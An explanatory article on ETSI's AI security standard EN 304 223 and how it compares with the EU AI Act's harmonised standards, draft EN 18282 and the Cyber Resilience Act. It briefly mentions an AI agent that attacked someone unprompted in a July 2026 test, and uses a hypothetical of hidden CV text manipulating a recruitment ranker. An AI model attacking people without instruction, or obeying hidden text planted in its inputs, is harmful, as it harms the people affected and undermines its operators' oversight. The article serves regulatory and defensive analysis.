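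When ETSI announced the standard, it said a report on generative AI would apply the principles to that field and give "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. The report, TR 104 159, came out the same month, but as a Technical Report it contains no requirements. In the same announcement, Scott Cadzow said organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that were secure by design. The requirements his committee has published fall well short of justifying that claim for agents.

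## The committee's standards and European Union law

In October 2023 ETSI said that turning its AI group into a technical committee would help it "to answer the EU AI Act". By late 2026 the committee had written none of the harmonised standards for the Act, because the European Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for all of them. The committee's standard EN 304 223 therefore has no special status under the Act.

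### From request to presumption of conformity

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose between job candidates. Under Article 15, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate for a particular product. A harmonised standard is meant to supply that detail, and it acquires legal effect in six steps:

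1. **Request:** the Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations to write certain standards by a deadline.
2. **Acceptance:** each organisation named in the request accepts or refuses it.
3. **Drafting:** experts write the text. Commission officials can attend as observers, but they don't vote or draft. An annex to each standard shows which clauses cover which requirements of the law.
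4. **Enquiry and vote:** national standards bodies comment on the draft and approve it.
5. **Assessment:** the Commission checks the finished standard against the request and the law.
6. **Citation:** if the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Only citation creates the presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume a high-risk system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard on keeping logs therefore creates no presumption that a system is secure. Before citation, following the standard has no legal effect, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

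### The request to CEN and CENELEC

ActuIA reports that the European Commission had earlier included CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in its plans for the AI Act. But the Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) asked only CEN and CENELEC for standards. The draft didn't explain why, though it credited ETSI with "specific expertise" in matters such as security. It told CEN and CENELEC to consult ETSI about contributing to the cybersecurity standard, and to give reasons if the three couldn't agree.

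The Commission adopted the request in May 2023, five months before ETSI announced its new committee. So ETSI was removing a legal barrier to work that the Commission had already assigned to others. It could still hope for a part in the revised request that would follow the final text of the Act. The revision came in June 2025, when ETSI's committee was 18 months old, and the Commission again addressed the request only to CEN and CENELEC.

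The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gives ETSI an indirect role. CEN and CENELEC must take ETSI's work into account "where appropriate" on security, on specifications for particular sectors, and on testing high-risk systems. They must also try to cooperate with ETSI and must report on how they have used its work.

ETSI could have been consulted and had its work read through its old industry group, and forming a technical committee did not give it a larger role. *SR on AI* (Holoyad, 2023) describes a plan for a joint group on cybersecurity led by JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. Experts from ETSI and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join, but the convenors and editors would come from JTC 21 and its sister committee on cybersecurity. By September 2023, JTC 21's work programme already listed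 the industry group's work on traceability, deepfakes, hardware, and attacks and defences, according to *European standardisation synergy* (Holoyad, 2023).

The change could still be useful for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for such models. If it does, ETSI's committee will be eligible to write them.

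### The draft standard for Article 15

A JTC 21 working group is writing draft EN 18282, the cybersecurity standard for Article 15. The national enquiry on the draft opened in May 2026, and DIN, the German standards body, took comments until 15 July (DIN, 2026).

Article 15 names five problems that high-risk systems may need to deal with: poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It also names five things to do about them: prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. CEN-CENELEC organised the draft's central chapter around these lists, with a subclause for each of the 25 combinations. ETSI's reissued mitigation report lists the same five verbs but doesn't sort the defences by them.

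The draft also has clauses on testing for poisoning, evasion and loss of confidentiality, and about a page on threats to generative AI. Another clause covers acceptance criteria for judging whether a test result is good enough. EN 304 223 requires testing but sets no such criteria. The draft's clause on them is less than a page long, so companies will probably have to choose many of the limits themselves.

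The draft has other limits. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider can use a different measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft leaves out the ordinary security of servers and software, which EN 304 223 covers. CEN-CENELEC defines the cybersecurity of AI as resilience against malicious third parties, so an AI agent that attacks someone without being instructed to, as a model did in the July 2026 test, would mostly fall outside the definition.

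### Late standards and new deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the full set of standards, and then the extended deadline in August. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the delay was one reason EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in the Act, including recruitment. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, they apply from 2 August 2028.

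If EN 18282 comes out as planned on 12 January 2027, companies will have less than eleven months to apply it before the first of these deadlines. The Commission will also need time to assess the standard before citing it. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission might have to extend it if there is another long delay.

The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

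### What compliance with EN 304 223 is worth

The Commission cited the first harmonised standard for the Act in October 2026. It was EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The Parliament's briefing describes the rest of the requested standards as still in development. The Commission has not cited EN 304 223.

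Suppose a company sells recruitment software that ranks job applications, and an applicant hides text in a CV that pushes it to the top. In 2028 an authority asks the company how it protects the software against such tricks. If the Commission has cited EN 18282 and the company follows it, the authority must start by presuming that the protection is adequate, as far as the standard covers the point. If the company follows only EN 304 223, it doesn't get that presumption. It can submit its risk assessment, logs and test reports as evidence, but it must explain why they show compliance with Article 15, and the authority may disagree.

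This does not make the company's choice unlawful, since harmonised standards are voluntary too. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, so it won't affect many other companies. A furniture shop's customer-service assistant, for example, is unlikely to count as high-risk.

The Commission could not easily solve the problem by citing EN 304 223. ETSI didn't write it in response to a request, and the text would probably fail the Commission's assessment. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission describes a checklist for harmonised standards, which says that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. EN 304 223 relies on words such as "appropriate", contains no test methods, and includes duties such as training staff.

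The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, could not support the Act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense. The same objection could apply to EN 304 223, because the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ETSI lets operators choose controls according to their own tolerance for risk.

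### The Cyber Resilience Act

A company can also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements through another law. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, and it takes full effect in December 2027. Under its Article 12, a product that is also a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions:

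- The product meets the essential security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet that law's requirements too.
- The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition requires the recruitment company to show that it has dealt with attacks specific to AI, such as manipulated CVs, even if it installs security updates promptly. Article 12 covers only cybersecurity, so the company has to show separately that its software is accurate and robust. The Commission wants the two sets of rules to fit together, so it has told CEN and CENELEC to take account of the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements when they write the AI cybersecurity standard.

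ETSI has a formal role under this law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is addressed to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. In August 2026 ETSI sent 17 draft standards to national bodies for approval. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, lists the products they cover:

- **Software:** operating systems, browsers, password managers, antivirus programs, boot managers, virtualisation containers, and software for managing digital certificates.
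- **Networks:** routers, modems and switches; firewalls; virtual private networks; network interfaces; network management systems; and systems that collect and analyse security alerts.
- **Consumer devices:** smart home appliances, home security systems, connected toys and wearables.

Several of the drafts require modern cryptography, secure default settings, an inventory of software components, and updates after sale. ETSI expected to finish all 17 by December 2026. None is specifically about AI systems, although some of the products they cover may contain AI. Recruitment software isn't among those products.

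ETSI posted the drafts in the online folder of TC CYBER, its cybersecurity committee, which evidently wrote them. Since TC CYBER already existed in 2023, ETSI didn't need to change the AI group's status to answer this request.

### The gaps that ENISA and ETSI found

In March 2023, before the Commission adopted its first request, ENISA studied which standards for AI security were missing. Digital Watch's *ENISA explores cybersecurity of AI and standardisation* reports that ENISA started from the premise that what applies to software "could be applicable to AI". Existing standards on information security and quality management could therefore reduce many of the risks, with guidance on how to apply them to AI.

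ENISA also found gaps that guidance alone would not fill. Existing standards did not adequately cover the traceability of data and AI components, or ways to measure robustness. Some defences were still being researched and were not ready to standardise. Standards were also lacking on the skills and tools of the people who assess AI systems. ENISA warned that AI committees and cybersecurity committees might deal with trustworthiness separately.

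ETSI has since done more to meet the first need than to fill the gaps. EN 304 223 and its guide largely apply familiar security practice to AI, which is the kind of help ENISA asked for. ETSI has also published a report on tracing models, but its standard includes no measure of robustness, and its specification on assessing compliance was still unfinished in early 2026.

By May 2025, the AI committee had published its own analysis, TR 104 065. The report compares the standards the AI Act needs with the plans of all ETSI's technical groups, to identify gaps and ways to fill them. Cadzow said the specification that became EN 304 223, together with other ETSI work, "maps to most of the requirements" in the Act. He acknowledged that ETSI's exclusion from the request affected the report "to some extent", but considered ETSI's output still valid for the Act.

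Such a mapping shows that two documents cover the same subject, but their requirements may still differ. The table compares four of the Act's requirements with EN 304 223. The last column uses a list of standards from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website.

| AI Act requirement for high-risk systems | EN 304 223 | AI Act standard |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12: the system can record events automatically | Operators shall log system and user actions | Draft EN 18229-1 |
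| Article 14: people can oversee the system effectively | Developers and operators should build in the capability for oversight | Draft EN 18229-3 |
| Article 15: protection against AI-specific attacks, where appropriate | Systems shall withstand adversarial attacks, but evasion isn't named | Draft EN 18282 |
| Article 17: the provider has a quality management system | Some related duties, such as documentation, but no complete system | EN 18286, published |

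EN 304 223 matches the Act well on logging. On human oversight, the Act requires measures that ETSI generally only recommends, so a company could comply with the standard and still break the law. Cadzow's claim is a fair description of the subjects covered, but it would mislead a company that took it as a promise of compliance.

### Duplication or a usable baseline

EN 304 223 and EN 18282 will overlap, and a company with a high-risk system may have to work with both. The recruitment company would analyse threats, document its data and test its model under each standard. The standards also use "operator" differently. In the CEN-CENELEC draft, as in the AI Act, "operator" includes importers and distributors, while ETSI's "system operator" is the organisation that deploys or maintains a system. Staff who used one checklist for both could easily assign a duty to the wrong company.

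Two parallel efforts also compete for a limited number of experts. In slides from 2024, CEN-CENELEC asked how JTC 21 could write its standards in two years instead of the usual three to five, and proposed collaborating with ETSI as part of the answer. ETSI published EN 304 223 five months before draft EN 18282 went to enquiry, which left little time to build on it. The draft has no normative references, so a company can comply with it without consulting any ETSI document.

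One argument for EN 304 223 as a baseline is that companies have been able to use its provisions since April 2025. The standard also applies to the many AI systems that are not high-risk, and it covers the ordinary security that EN 18282 leaves out. ETSI's standards are free, which matters to small companies, whereas DIN charges at least 149.80 euros for the English text of the EN 18282 draft.

The work on EN 304 223 was also easier for outsiders to follow in one respect, because the British government had consulted the public on the code behind it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large companies dominated the writing of the AI Act standards and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. Citing a survey by JTC 21, the Commission replied that more than half of the committee's experts were independent or came from civil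 society, public authorities and academia. But it accepted that the committee's online platform names only the national body that appointed each expert. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The argument for a baseline is stronger, provided nobody presents EN 304 223 as proof of compliance with the Act. Little of the work would be wasted, because the recruitment company needs an inventory of its assets, tight permissions, logs and supplier checks whichever standard it follows, and it can put these in place now. It should then use draft EN 18282 to plan its defences and tests against particular attacks, and check the result against the final text before December 2027. A company that did nothing until the Commission cited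 EN 18282 would avoid some duplicated paperwork, but its system would be less secure in the meantime.
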